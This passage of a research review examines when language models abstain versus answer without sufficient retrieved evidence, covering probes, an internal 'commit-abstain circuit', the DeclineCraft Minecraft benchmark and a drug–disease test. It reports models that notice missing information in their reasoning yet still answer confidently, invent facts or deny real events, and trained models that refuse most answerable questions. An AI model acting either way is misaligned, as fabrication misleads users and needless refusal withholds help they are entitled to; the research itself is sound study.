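| 400 random "I don't know" | 23.0 | 1.2 | 75.8 | 41.6 | 0.8 | 57.6 |
| 400 "I don't know" for insufficient context | 23.0 | 2.2 | 74.8 | 41.2 | 2.0 | 56.8 |

Models trained on "I don't know" examples abstained more often than models trained on the original answers. But the untrained model abstained more often than any trained model, and it was wrong less often.

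Two details of the design may have contributed to the failure. The context was insufficient for about 56% of the HotpotQA questions in the training pool, or roughly 1,120 of every 2,000. Replacing 400 answers therefore left some 720 examples that taught the model to answer without enough evidence. Training was also unstable, and the team kept the saved version that gave the most correct answers, which favors versions that rarely abstain. This training method failed, but others have had more success.

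The second remedy, selective generation, leaves the model unchanged and adds a separate decision about whether to show its answer. Because abstaining whenever the context is insufficient would discard many correct answers, Joren and colleagues combine two signals. The first is the model's confidence in its own answer. Open models produce 20 answers to a question and then judge several times whether an answer is correct. This would cost too much with commercial models, so they instead state their two most likely answers and a probability for each. The second is a label from FLAMe, a smaller model that rates the context as sufficient or insufficient.

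A logistic regression, a simple statistical formula, then weights the two signals to estimate the risk that the answer is wrong. The system withholds the answer if the risk exceeds a cutoff, which the operator can set to favor either more answers (higher coverage) or a larger share of correct ones among those given (higher selective accuracy).

Adding the sufficiency label raised selective accuracy by 2–10% for Gemini, GPT and Gemma compared with using confidence alone. The gain was above 10% for Gemma on HotpotQA when the system answered only the safest questions, and above 5% for Gemini on the same dataset when it answered about 70% of them. Gemma showed no gain on MuSiQue, where the formula gave the sufficiency label a weight of zero. Gemma answered only 18.4% of MuSiQue questions correctly, so its confidence alone may have captured most of what could be predicted.

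FLAMe splits the context into pieces of 1,600 tokens and labels the whole context sufficient if any one piece is. It can therefore mislabel a context as insufficient when the answer depends on facts in two different pieces.

Judging whether documents are sufficient to answer a question remains difficult. Chen and colleagues reran Joren and colleagues' rating prompt on GPT-6 Luna, an OpenAI model released in September 2026. They measured how often the model rated the sufficient case in a matched pair above the insufficient one, counting a tie as half. GPT-6 Luna scored 0.784, where chance is 0.5, and their own method, which combines three small models, scored 0.837. Using their method as a filter in front of the 12 open models reduced the share of insufficient cases that the models answered from 63.6% to 51.1%, but it also reduced the share of sufficient cases they answered from 86.1% to 78.3%.

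### Looking for the gap inside the model

A model that answers without sufficient evidence may have failed to detect the gap, or it may have detected the gap and answered anyway. Its answer looks the same in both cases, so researchers have examined its activations, the numbers that the network computes as it processes a prompt. If a simple classifier, called a probe, can predict from these numbers whether the evidence is sufficient, then the model contains information about the gap.

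Huq, Child and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing Before Answering*, trained probes on 16 models with 90 million to 32 billion parameters. They paired each of 2,391 questions with three sets of five documents: one that contained the answer, one with only related documents that lacked it, and one that included two versions of the same document with different answers. They replaced the names in the documents with invented ones so that the models could not answer from memory.

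For each model, the probe used the activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. It correctly labelled the documents as sufficient, insufficient or conflicting in 69% to 91% of cases, where chance is 33%. Activations from the middle layers were usually the most informative. When the team shuffled the training labels, accuracy dropped to chance.

Prompting the models to report missing or conflicting evidence worked much worse than using probes. Most models stayed close to chance across four prompts. For Qwen3.5-9B, the probe reached 91% and the best prompt reached 34%. gpt-oss-20b, the only reasoning model tested, was an exception, reaching 82% with both the probe and its best prompt. The comparison favors the probes because they were trained on thousands of labeled examples. Several of the models also hadn't been trained to follow instructions, so they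 answered every question regardless of the prompt.

Two models that do follow instructions make a fairer comparison. The table gives the percentage of cases each model handled correctly, averaged over the four prompts, next to the result for that model's probe.

| Model | Sufficient: prompts | Sufficient: probe | Insufficient: prompts | Insufficient: probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 73 | 85 | 66 | 87 |
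| OLMo-3.1-32B-Instruct | 41 | 86 | 97 | 93 |

OLMo abstained on nearly every question whose documents lacked the answer, but it also failed to answer most of the questions whose documents contained it. Qwen answered more questions in both groups. Probes of the two models performed almost equally well, so the models seem to carry similar information about the evidence but use it differently, as if they had different thresholds for answering.

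But a probe can succeed for the wrong reason. Chen and colleagues showed this with a score that only counts how many of the question's important words appear in each passage. The score identified the sufficient member of each pair in one set 94.1% of the time, because the replacement passages shared fewer words with the question. Huq and colleagues built their insufficient sets in a similar way, by leaving out the document with the answer. Their conflicting sets also contain two nearly identical documents, so a probe could detect that similarity rather than the contradiction.

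A classifier based on word counts alone stays near chance, at 36%. But it adds up a separate weight for each word, so it cannot detect a match between the question and a document, and its result doesn't rule out matching as a shortcut.

The probes were also sensitive to changes in the input. They did worse when the question came before the documents. A probe for Llama-3.2-3B trained on five documents dropped from 84% to 68% with twenty. On RAGTruth, a collection of more natural examples, four probes scored 84–92%, but only 0.63–0.65 on a measure that weights both classes equally, so they probably did poorly on the rarer class.

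Chen and colleagues' results provide a stricter test because they controlled for several of these shortcuts. One of their three small models uses the activations of Qwen2.5-1.5B. On its own, it ranked the sufficient evidence higher 74.4% of the time, compared with 66.4% when they asked Qwen a yes-or-no question. The activations therefore contain information about whether the evidence is sufficient, but the signal can be weak. On invented news stories with a needed passage removed, ranking by activations was correct only 58.3% of the time.

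### From a signal to a decision

In *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*, Lavi, Milo and Geva (2025) changed models' activations to test whether the information in them affects what the models do. They averaged a model's activations over unanswerable questions and subtracted the average over answerable ones, which gave a direction pointing from answerable to unanswerable questions. When they added enough of this direction to the activations of Llama-3-8B and Gemma-3-12B, the models abstained in 96% of cases. Removing it pushed the models toward answering, even when the passage was insufficient.

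Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, traced the decision to particular parts of the network. They studied ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Some of the questions have no known answer, and others come with a passage that doesn't answer them or with a needed document removed. Before a model writes its first token, it gives every possible token a score. Nguyen and colleagues compare the best score among tokens that begin an abstention, such as the first token of "Unanswerable", with the best score among all the others:

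margin = best score of a token that begins an answer − best score of a token that begins an abstention

A positive margin predicts that the model will answer, and the margin's sign matched the model's behavior in 97.6% of cases. Margins were generally lower for unanswerable questions, so they partly reflected whether the documents contained the answer. But the margin was still positive for 27% of unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% for Qwen 3.5 9B to 41% for Gemma 3 4B.

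The margin is the sum of contributions from the network's attention heads, which move information between tokens, and its MLP blocks, which process each token separately. To find which of these components matter, the team gave each one a dial from 0 (off) to 1 (on) and adjusted the dials to separate answerable from unanswerable questions. It then pushed all the dials toward 1 in one run and toward 0 in another. The components whose dials resisted the push form what the team calls the commit-abstain circuit, which contains a median of 5.2% of a model's components.

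Components that favor answering tend to come earlier in the network than those that favor abstaining. On a typical unanswerable question, the margin in favor of answering grows over roughly the first 80% of the layers. The late components then reduce it, but sometimes not by enough to make it negative.

Strengthening the abstention components up to threefold reduced the rate of unsupported answers on unanswerable questions from 29.6% to 19.7%, but raised the rate of wrongful abstentions on answerable questions from 32.0% to 41.5%. A higher answering threshold would have the same two effects. Even multiplying these components' output by 1,000 did not eliminate unsupported answers.

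The two groups of components are less distinct than their names suggest. As expected, switching off the abstention components turned more abstentions into answers than answers into abstentions. Switching off the answering components had the same effect, but more strongly. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the answering components also help to tell answerable from unanswerable questions. They say the circuit describes groups of components, not what each component does.

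A small network trained to decide from the circuit's activity whether the model should answer was right in 81.4% of cases, 12.2 percentage points more than the sign of the margin. The same network trained on an equal number of components from outside the circuit did no better than the margin. Using the circuit's activity reduced wrongful abstentions from 32.0% to 12.7%. If the test questions were evenly split between answerable and unanswerable, as the figures imply, unsupported answers fell only from about 30% to 25%. Most of the improvement therefore came from answering questions that the model would have wrongly declined. A stricter cutoff would prevent more unsupported answers but cause more abstentions.

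Together, these experiments support a limited version of the view that a model can detect missing evidence and still answer. Information about the gap is often present in the model before it starts answering, and changing that information changes whether it answers or abstains. But an average difference between two groups of questions doesn't show that the model detected the gap in any particular case. For many of the unsupported answers, even a probe trained on the circuit found too little sign of a gap to justify abstaining.

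Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before answering, which gives more direct evidence about single cases. In *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) used a language model to check these steps for signs that the reasoning model had detected missing information. After training that rewarded abstention, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking detected missing information in 77.8% of questions that lacked a needed premise, but abstained on only 63.6%. So in at least 14 of every 100 such questions, it identified that something was missing and still gave a definite answer. For a reasoning model from DeepSeek, the figures were 64.7% and 52.7%. Training the models to judge whether a question is answerable before trying to solve it nearly closed the gap between detection and abstention. These questions came without retrieved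 documents, so the rates may be different in RAG.

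## One question about a missing fact, three incompatible answers

In the video game *Minecraft*, copper horse armor gives a horse 4 armor points. In *DECLINECRAFT*, Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026) asked how many points it gives, using models whose documents predate the item and describe only leather, iron, gold and diamond horse armor. Three models gave mutually incompatible answers.

- Gemma 4 31B abstained. It replied that the context did not contain the answer and that it would need to know whether copper horse armor exists.
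- Qwen3 32B denied the premise. It called copper horse armor "not a recognized item in the game", concluded that it would give 0 points, and offered the value for golden horse armor instead.
- Llama 3.3 70B filled the gap with a number, 8.

The third answer came from Llama, which had no documents. When it was given retrieved passages, it abstained too. So part of the disagreement came from different evidence, but Gemma and Qwen both had the documents and still answered differently.

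### How the benchmark makes a fact go missing

This question comes from DeclineCraft, a benchmark built from the dated page histories of the Minecraft Wiki. Thakur and colleagues let the models search only 2,642 pages, each as it stood on 31 March 2025. A second set contains 170 pages that first appeared after that date, including the page on copper horse armor from July 2025. The benchmark has 700 answerable questions about facts in the old pages and 300 unanswerable ones about facts in the new pages.

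The language model Qwen3.5 122B wrote both kinds of question in the same way. It invented a short scene from old passages, such as a player riding across the plains, then added a question about one fact from a related page. The scene biases the search toward familiar material. For 71.3% of the unanswerable questions, the search returned at least one of the passages used to write the scene. These passages are on topic but don't help answer the question. Without the scenes, ten models' average abstention rate on the unanswerable questions rose from 50.9% to 57.4%.

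Gemma 4 31B then rejected any supposedly unanswerable question that the old pages already answered, and the team reviewed the remaining ones by hand. The wording of the questions provides little evidence of whether they are answerable. A classifier that saw the questions without the names of game items scored 0.57 at distinguishing answerable from unanswerable ones, where 0.5 is chance.

A model may have seen a page in training even if the page is left out of the documents it is given. Some models, including the Qwen models, came out after the cut-off date, and their developers do not publish when the training data end. To check for leaks, the team asked every model the 300 unanswerable questions without documents. GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI, scored 19.8%. Its training data end in June 2024, before any of the new pages existed, so it must have guessed from the game's older rules.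 No other model scored higher, so the check found no sign that any of them had learned the new pages. It can't rule out small leaks, because a model that had learned a few new facts but guessed less often would also score below 19.8%.

When GPT-OSS did answer one of these questions, it earned about a fifth of the available credit. If that is its chance of being right, then by the answering-threshold formula, guessing is worthwhile only when the penalty for a wrong answer is less than about a quarter of the reward for a right one.

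The team tested 27 models. It ran 13 of them both with and without thinking (written reasoning steps), which makes 40 configurations. Each configuration answered all 1,000 questions under three conditions:

- no documents;
- one search, which returned five passages;
- repeated search, in which the model judged whether the five passages were enough and could request up to two more rounds.

The instructions let models use their own knowledge as well as the passages, and gave them a sentence to reply with if they could not answer.

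### Abstention with and without documents

An answer counts as a correct abstention only if the model acknowledges that it lacks the information, without denying the premise or answering anyway. The table gives averages over the 40 configurations, in percent.

| | No documents | One search | Repeated search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanswerable: abstained | 17.1 | 56.4 | 46.4 |
| Unanswerable: denied the premise | 32.4 | 13.8 | 17.5 |
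| Unanswerable: gave an answer | 50.5 | 29.8 | 36.1 |
| Answerable: attempted | 90.6 | 97.3 | 97.9 |
| Answerable: accuracy | 24.3 | 68.5 | 69.3 |

One search significantly raised correct abstention in 38 of the 40 configurations and significantly lowered it in none. The passages never contained the missing fact, so they probably helped by showing the models what their sources covered. For example, a list of four kinds of horse armor makes it easier to notice that copper is missing. The passages did more than make the models cautious, because the models also attempted more of the answerable questions. Greater caution alone would have made them attempt fewer.

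The instructions may account for some of the increase. Without documents, a model had to decline if its own knowledge lacked the answer, but with documents it had to decline if "the provided context or your own knowledge" lacked it. The second instruction could mean that a model should decline whenever the passages lack the answer.

Search can also have the opposite effect. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) found that search lowered the average abstention rate on unanswerable questions from 54.7% to 47.7%. More than half of that drop came from one small model, Hermes3-3B, whose rate fell from 60.8% to 27.5%. The average for the other eight models fell only from 52.7% to 50.2%.

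The two benchmarks also use different kinds of question. Xie and colleagues include questions such as who won the 2030 World Cup, where a model can tell from the question alone that the answer is unavailable and has little to gain from a search. The wording of the copper horse armor question gives no such indication.

The averages hide large differences between models. These are some of the configurations, again in percent.

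| Model | Abstained: no documents | One search | Repeated search | Accuracy on answerable questions, one search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, no thinking | 45.0 | 87.7 | 84.0 | 56.8 |
| Gemma 4 31B, no thinking | 6.0 | 83.3 | 76.0 | 69.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 17.7 | 73.7 | 66.0 | 68.1 |
| GPT-5 mini | 43.0 | 70.3 | 52.7 | 73.9 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 2.0 | 60.3 | 45.0 | 71.6 |
| OLMo 3 32B Think | 9.3 | 56.3 | 24.7 | 62.8 |
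| Qwen3 32B, thinking | 10.5 | 52.0 | 45.8 | 70.6 |
| Qwen3.5 27B, no thinking | 2.3 | 36.0 | 19.7 | 77.2 |
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 8.7 | 13.0 | 6.0 | 72.0 |

With one search, the share of unanswerable questions on which models correctly abstained ranged from 13.0% for Qwen3-Next to 87.7% for Gemini 2.5 Flash without thinking. Gemini's lead partly reflects a general tendency to abstain, since it attempted only 78.7% of the answerable questions. Gemma 4 31B abstained almost as often on the unanswerable questions but attempted 95.7% of the answerable ones. Qwen3.5 27B had the highest accuracy of all 40 configurations but correctly abstained on only about a third of the unanswerable questions.

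Larger models answered more accurately, but neither size nor release date was significantly associated with correct abstention. The size comparison covers only 20 models, too few to rule out a moderate association. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), an older and broader study, similarly found that increasing the size of Llama models from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters had almost no effect on abstention.

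### Denying that the thing exists

Without documents, premise denials were almost twice as common as abstentions. A list of four materials from March 2025 can't show what the game contains when someone asks later, so it doesn't justify a denial, even though correcting a supposed mistake in the question can look careful.

The Columbia Journalism Review article *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026) describes a similar case involving real news. In January 2026, hours after the United States captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, *Wired* asked several chatbots about the capture. ChatGPT replied, "That didn't happen." Perplexity also rejected the premise and suggested that the user had probably seen misinformation. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus notes in *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news* that Claude and Google's chatbot did not make this error.

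When asked the same question two days later, ChatGPT searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in that time, so CJR attributes the difference to whether the system searched. Two ChatGPT users could therefore get contradictory answers if only one of their questions triggered a search.

Researchers disagree about how to score denials. *PhantomBench* (2026), which asks models about things that do not exist, counts pointing out a problem in the question as a form of abstention. Xie and colleagues include the question of how many eggs tigers lay, and a model is plainly right to reject the premise that tigers lay eggs. But a model doesn't have good grounds for denying that a game item exists if the item might have appeared after its training.

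The scoring rule changes how models compare. With one search, Command A, a model from Cohere, abstained correctly on 69.7% of the unanswerable questions and the Qwen3.5 family on 35.1%. If denials that the fact exists also count as correct, the figures are 72.0% and 73.9%. The two decline to answer about equally often, but Qwen3.5 responds with a denial much more often than Command A does.

Under this lenient rule, newer models do score significantly better than older ones, because they give more denials. The findings about retrieval mostly hold. One search still significantly raises the rate in 32 of the 40 configurations, and repeated search still lowers it in 22.

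### What thinking does to abstention

Without documents, turning on thinking significantly lowered the rate of correct abstention for 8 of the 13 models where thinking can be switched on and off, and raised it for none. The average drop was 14 percentage points. With one search, the average barely changed, because some models improved and others got worse. The table gives the percentage of correct abstentions for four of these models.

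| Model | No documents: thinking off | Thinking on | One search: thinking off | Thinking on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 23.0 | 22.2 | 35.0 | 63.4 |
| Qwen3 30B-A3B | 49.0 | 11.4 | 44.7 | 60.5 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 6.0 | 6.7 | 83.3 | 65.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45.0 | 6.7 | 87.7 | 73.7 |

Because each model answered the same questions in both modes, Thakur and colleagues could track how individual answers changed. Without documents, thinking turned 372 abstentions into premise denials and only 51 denials into abstentions. Slightly more than half of the abstentions that changed became denials, and the rest became answers. A model that thinks may go through what it can recall about the game, fail to find the item, and conclude that the item does not exist. The team did not test this explanation.

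When documents were provided, thinking also led five models, mostly from the Qwen3 family, to abstain where they had otherwise attempted an answer. Extra reasoning steps can therefore help a model detect that the passages lack a fact, but they can also help it produce an argument that the fact can't exist.

Under the lenient rule, thinking without documents is no longer harmful. On average, the models declined slightly more often with thinking than without it, but they declined in a different form.

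Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were adapted from and found that abstention was 24% lower on average. A strict view of denials can't explain this drop, because the study counts pointing out what makes a question unanswerable as abstention. The reasoning models often invented the missing information and then answered definitively, even when they had expressed doubt in their written steps. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) also reports a gap between recognizing that a problem is unsolvable and abstaining. All these models are from 2025 or earlier, and newer results from DeclineCraft suggest that the effect depends on the model and on whether it has documents.

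### Why more searching can hurt

One unanswerable question asks for the "archetypes", or types, of the Sulfur Cube, a creature that developers added to the game after the cut-off date. The Sulfur Cube has twelve archetypes. GPT-OSS 120B gave three different responses, depending on how it could search.

1. Without documents, it invented three types.
2. With one search, it replied that the context did not contain the answer.
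3. With repeated search, it found a page on an older creature, the Magma Cube. It then claimed that people sometimes call this creature a Sulfur Cube and listed its three sizes.

The later searches returned information close enough to the missing fact for the model to use in its place. Repeated search significantly lowered correct abstention in 30 of 40 configurations and raised it in none, while accuracy on answerable questions rose by less than one point. Correct abstention fell by 10 points on average, with answers replacing about 6 of those points and denials about 4.

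Thakur and colleagues say they cannot isolate which part of the process causes this. Repeated search adds text, changes the search queries, and asks the model to judge whether the context is sufficient to answer, but not whether to answer at all. The final prompt contains the question and all the passages, but not the model's earlier verdict that they were insufficient.

More text seems to explain part of the drop. Eleven models abstained correctly on 56.8% of the unanswerable questions with five passages from a single search, on 51.7% with ten, and on 44.9% with repeated search.

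Passages that match the question more closely may also make models less likely to abstain when they should. Among 12 models, correct abstention averaged 59.4% with keyword search and 52.2% with search by meaning. The default method, which combines the two, gave 54.7%. When the team added query rewriting and a second model to re-sort the results, the average fell to 49.8%. Few of these differences were significant for any single model. But keyword search made every model 3 to 6 points less accurate on answerable questions than the default did.

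A failed keyword search may be easier to recognize. In *Rethinking Agentic RAG* (2026), a model writes searches that require particular words, so the results show when nothing matches. When the researchers had removed the passages supporting an answer, the model refused to answer 82.8% of the time, compared with 76.7% for a system that searches by both keywords and meaning.

In *Search Engines Never Say No*, Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026) tested what happens when a search tool reports a failure instead of returning the closest passages it has. They took questions that Wikipedia answers, deleted the relevant passages from the search index, and let models search up to eight times. With the ordinary tool, which returns the closest passages, 65% of the wrong answers copied words from an irrelevant passage.

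When the tool instead returned a message that it had found nothing reliable, average abstention rose from 23% to 97% for two Qwen3 models and from 28% to 57% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Adding a low-confidence warning to the usual passages made little difference. The models could abstain when the tool plainly reported that the answer was missing, but they usually answered when it returned related text. The tool's reports in this test were always correct because the researchers knew which answers they had deleted. Automatic detectors caught far fewer of the gaps.

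A true but partial fact can have a similar effect. *Anchored Confabulation* (2026) used questions that require three linked facts and gave a model one of them. This raised a measure of confident fabrication from 0.613 to 0.656 when the prompt also held retrieved passages. Without passages, the measure fell from 0.594 to 0.534, but the change was not statistically significant. *Anchored Confabulation* proposes that the true fact anchors the chain and the passages make the invented links look plausible. The effect is small, and the experiments did not test repeated search.

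When Xie and colleagues raised the search limit for OpenAI's o4-mini from 0 to 19, its accuracy on answerable questions peaked at around seven searches and then leveled off, while its abstention rate on unanswerable ones kept falling.

They also sorted retrieved documents by whether they seemed to support an answer or indicated that there was none. Six models abstained on 16–20% of the unanswerable questions when every document seemed to support an answer, and on 89–99% when every document indicated that there was none. But only 13–22% of the retrieved documents indicated that there was no answer, because people mostly write down what is known. For example, a *Minecraft* page from March 2025 can't include a warning about an item from July.

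### Models trained to abstain

Some developers have trained models specifically to abstain, and Thakur and colleagues tested three. Two come from Trust-Align, introduced in *Measuring and Enhancing Trustworthiness of LLMs in RAG through Grounded Attributions* (2024), which trains a model to answer only from the retrieved documents. The third comes from *Abstain-R1* (2026), which rewards a model for abstaining and then stating what information is missing. All three build on small Qwen2.5 models from 2024. The table compares them with those base models when each is given one search. All figures are percentages.

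| Trained model | Correct abstention: before | After | Answerable questions attempted after training | Accuracy: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust-Align 3B | 35.7 | 89.3 | 43.6 | 49.1 | 22.7 |
| Trust-Align 7B | 57.0 | 89.7 | 42.7 | 57.9 | 24.5 |
| Abstain-R1 3B | 35.7 | 87.7 | 73.1 | 49.1 | 44.9 |

The Trust-Align models lost more than half of their accuracy because they declined most of the answerable questions. When they did answer, they were about as accurate as before, so training had mainly raised their threshold for answering.

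The comparison puts Trust-Align at a disadvantage, since its developers trained the model to ignore its own knowledge. An instruction to answer only from the context has a similar effect on models without this training. When Thakur and colleagues gave six open models such an instruction and a single passage, the models declined 93–99% of the unanswerable questions and 33–78% of the answerable ones. For more than half of the answerable questions, the passage was the wrong one, so declining was often the only way to follow the instruction.

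Abstain-R1 lost much less, but its special prompt accounted for much of the result. With that prompt, the untrained model abstained correctly on 75.7% of the unanswerable questions and attempted 75.9% of the answerable ones. Training raised the first figure by 12 percentage points and lowered the second by about 3.

Thakur and colleagues conclude that training moves models along the existing trade-off between abstaining and answering, because other models achieve similar combinations of the two without it. This understates the benefit for Abstain-R1, which gained far more correct abstentions than it lost attempts to answer, compared with its starting model under the same prompt.

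In *To Answer or to Abstain*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B to search and answer, with a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and a fixed amount for abstaining. When abstaining earned 0.05, the model should have answered whenever it had more than a 5% chance of being right. Instead, a model that started without any examples of successful searching learned to refuse 99.9% of questions. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to refusing being much easier than carrying out a multi-step search.

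Their remedy sets the reward for each question according to how often the model had previously answered it correctly, and lowers the reward if the model starts refusing too often. They compared the methods on models that had first been trained on examples of searching.

| Reward for abstaining | Questions refused | Answers given that were right | All questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
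| None | 1.2% | 55.9% | 55.2% |
| Fixed at 0.2 | 23.9% | 64.9% | 48.8% |
| Adaptive | 19.2% | 66.2% | 52.9% |

The adaptive reward made answers more reliable than the fixed reward did and lost fewer correct answers. Zhang and colleagues tested only this model, on questions about Wikipedia, so it is unclear whether the method would help on a benchmark like DeclineCraft.

### Limits of the benchmark

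DeclineCraft covers one game, whose wiki suits the test unusually well because editors date every change and new items often resemble old ones. Documents in other fields may contain more errors or change less often. Thakur and colleagues also count a sensible guess as a failure. Some questions are about whether a new copper tool accepts an enchantment that the iron version accepts. A model that guesses yes may well be right, but they argue that it should abstain because neither the documents nor its training establishes the answer.

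Language models wrote, checked and scored the questions. Three people labeled 70 of the responses as abstentions, denials or answers, and the model that did the main labeling matched their majority label 96% of the time. Most of the disagreements were about responses that begin by abstaining and then deny the premise, and the main results depend on the distinction between abstentions and denials.

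Gemma 4 31B may have had an advantage because it helped check the questions. It removed the unanswerable candidates that it judged answerable from the old pages, so the test may have left out the questions most likely to mislead it.

The instructions did not include a warning that the game might contain items newer than the model's knowledge. They described the model as an expert system for the Minecraft Wiki, which may have encouraged it to treat its knowledge as complete. Thakur and colleagues have not tested whether such a warning would make the model deny a question's premise less often.

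Most of the 27 models are small or mid-sized. Those from OpenAI and Google are mainly cheaper versions such as GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, and none comes from Anthropic. Chandradevan and colleagues provide some evidence on newer and larger models. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 abstained on only 0.4–2.3% of questions when the answers were deleted from the search index. They often relied on memory and answered 28–42% of questions correctly without any supporting passage, but they gave wrong or hedged answers to 35–53%.

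These rates aren't comparable with DeclineCraft's, because the deleted facts were old enough for the models to have learned them, and a right answer from memory can be a success. The wrong answers show that the two models still answered many questions when they should have abstained. Their abstention rate rose by only about 2 points when the search tool returned a message that it had found nothing reliable. Telling the models to answer "unknown" when they had no supporting evidence raised the rate to about 17%.

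## Documents that name the disease family but not the disease

One medical database lists the cholesterol-lowering drug lovastatin as a treatment for familial hyperlipidemia, an inherited excess of fats in the blood. A search for what lovastatin treats may return a passage that mentions only hyperlipidemia, the broader family of disorders. The passage is accurate and rules out almost every other disease, but it doesn't specify which disease in the family the database lists.

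A passage that names only the disease family is insufficient by Joren and colleagues' definition, just like one that mentions no disease. *CLADE* (Rayeed, Stewart and Ma, 2026) argues that it is a separate case, because a catalogue of diseases can turn the family name into a short list of candidates. *RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) also treats the wrong level of detail as a different flaw from missing information. Rayeed and colleagues found that a family name makes models more willing to guess, a behavior they call "category-level answering from deficient evidence", or CLADE.

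Rayeed and colleagues took 3,444 facts about 574 drugs and checked what each drug's Wikipedia article and abstracts of medical papers contain. The facts come from PrimeKG, the database that Chandak, Huang and Zitnik (2023) present in *Building a knowledge graph to enable precision medicine*. The disease families come from MONDO, an ontology, or catalogue that places each disease under broader ones. A disease's family is any category one or two levels above it.

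- For 22.5% of the facts, the text names the disease.
- For 13.3%, it names only the family.
- For 64.2%, it names neither.

### The same pages, three rates of guessing

The test has 856 multiple-choice questions about which disease a drug treats, or which disease rules out its use. Each question comes with a page, an excerpt of up to 1,800 characters from the drug's texts. The page names the disease in 300 questions, only the disease's family in 256, and neither in 300. Each question offers five diseases and a sixth option, "Not enough information to tell".

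The wrong options are close relatives of the right disease where enough exist, and random diseases otherwise. A family name makes random diseases easy to eliminate, so the main results cover only the 481 questions whose wrong options are all close relatives. The table gives percentages for three small open models from 2024. Precision excludes questions a model declined to answer.

| Page | Outcome | Qwen2.5 7B | OLMo 2 7B | Granite 3.1 8B |
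|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names the disease | Right | 71.7 | 77.4 | 72.6 |
| | Wrong | 3.8 | 15.1 | 7.5 |
| | Declined | 24.5 | 7.5 | 19.8 |
| | Precision | 95.0 | 83.7 | 90.6 |
| Names only the family | Right | 26.5 | 37.2 | 30.2 |
| | Wrong | 18.1 | 44.7 | 26.5 |
| | Declined | 55.3 | 18.1 | 43.3 |
| | Precision | 59.4 | 45.5 | 53.3 |
| Names neither | Right | 13.8 | 30.6 | 15.0 |
| | Wrong | 2.5 | 24.4 | 10.0 |
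| | Declined | 83.8 | 45.0 | 75.0 |
| | Precision | 84.6 | 55.7 | 60.0 |

Given the same pages, which named only the disease family, Qwen declined to answer more than half of the questions and OLMo less than a fifth. OLMo answered about 37 more questions per 100 than Qwen did, giving about 11 more right answers and 27 more wrong ones. Choosing at random among five diseases would have been only slightly less accurate than these extra answers.

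The models split the same way on individual questions. On the lovastatin question, Qwen declined to answer without a page but chose the right disease when given one that mentions only hyperlipidemia. OLMo chose the right disease without the page but switched to a related disorder when given it.

### Comparing each question with itself

The three groups of questions cover different facts, some harder than others, so Rayeed and colleagues asked every question with and without its page and measured the change. They then compared the change for pages that name only the disease family with that for pages that name neither the family nor the disease. The table shows the percentage of questions each model declined to answer.

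| Model | Family only: no page | With page | Neither: no page | With page | Difference between the changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 32.1 | 55.3 | 59.4 | 83.8 | −1.1 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 6.5 | 18.1 | 11.2 | 45.0 | −22.1 |
| Granite 3.1 8B | 34.0 | 43.3 | 47.5 | 75.0 | −18.2 |

Averaged over the three models:

effect of the family name = 14.7 − 28.5 = −13.8 percentage points

Both kinds of page made the models decline more often than they did with no page, and documents had the same effect in DeclineCraft. The increase was about half as large for pages that mention only the disease family as for pages that name neither the family nor the disease. Family-only pages also gave much less protection against guessing, reducing wrong answers by 11.0 points compared with 18.8 for pages that name neither.

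For Qwen, the comparison removes almost the whole effect. Even without any text, it declined family-only questions far less often than the other questions, which suggests that those facts were more familiar to it. OLMo's rate of declining was already low without any text, at 6.5% of the family-only questions, compared with about a third for the other two models.

Of the 13.8 points, 7.7 are wrong answers and 6.1 are right ones, although the 6.1 is not statistically distinguishable from zero. If 44% of the extra answers are right, then under the answering-threshold formula they are worthwhile only when the penalty for a wrong answer is less than about 0.8 times the reward for a right one.

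### Swapping the disease for its family

Changes in percentage points are hard to compare when the starting rates differ as much as Qwen's do. A second experiment avoids this problem by keeping the question the same and editing its page. Rayeed and colleagues took 130 questions whose pages name the disease and made two further versions of each page. In one, the family name replaces every mention of the disease, so "familial hyperlipidemia" becomes "hyperlipidemia". In the other, every sentence that mentions the disease is gone. These are the percentages of questions that each model declined:

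| Version of the page | Qwen2.5 7B | OLMo 2 7B | Granite 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, with the disease | 27.7 | 6.2 | 23.8 |
| Family name instead | 43.8 | 7.7 | 40.8 |
| Sentences deleted | 70.0 | 18.5 | 56.2 |

On average, the models declined 17.4 points less often when the documents named only the disease family than when the sentences were deleted (95% confidence interval about 11.5 to 23.5 points). The question, the options and their order, and the model were the same in both cases, so something in the edited text must have caused the gap, not differences between facts. Qwen showed the largest effect here, although it had shown almost none in the first comparison.

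However, the edits don't fully isolate the effect of the family name, because deleting a sentence also removes the statement that the drug treats something, along with any other details in the sentence. Replacing the family name with a neutral phrase such as "a certain disease" would have shown how much of the effect comes from the name.

In this experiment, the family name added 12.3 points of right answers and 5.1 points of wrong ones compared with deletion. The facts tested were originally stated on the drug's page, and models tend to recall such facts better. In a separate test without documents, Qwen2.5 7B identified the right disease for 65.7% of facts stated in the drug's Wikipedia article and 39.6% of facts for which the article names only the family. A hint about the family probably helps a model that can already partly recall the answer and misleads it otherwise.

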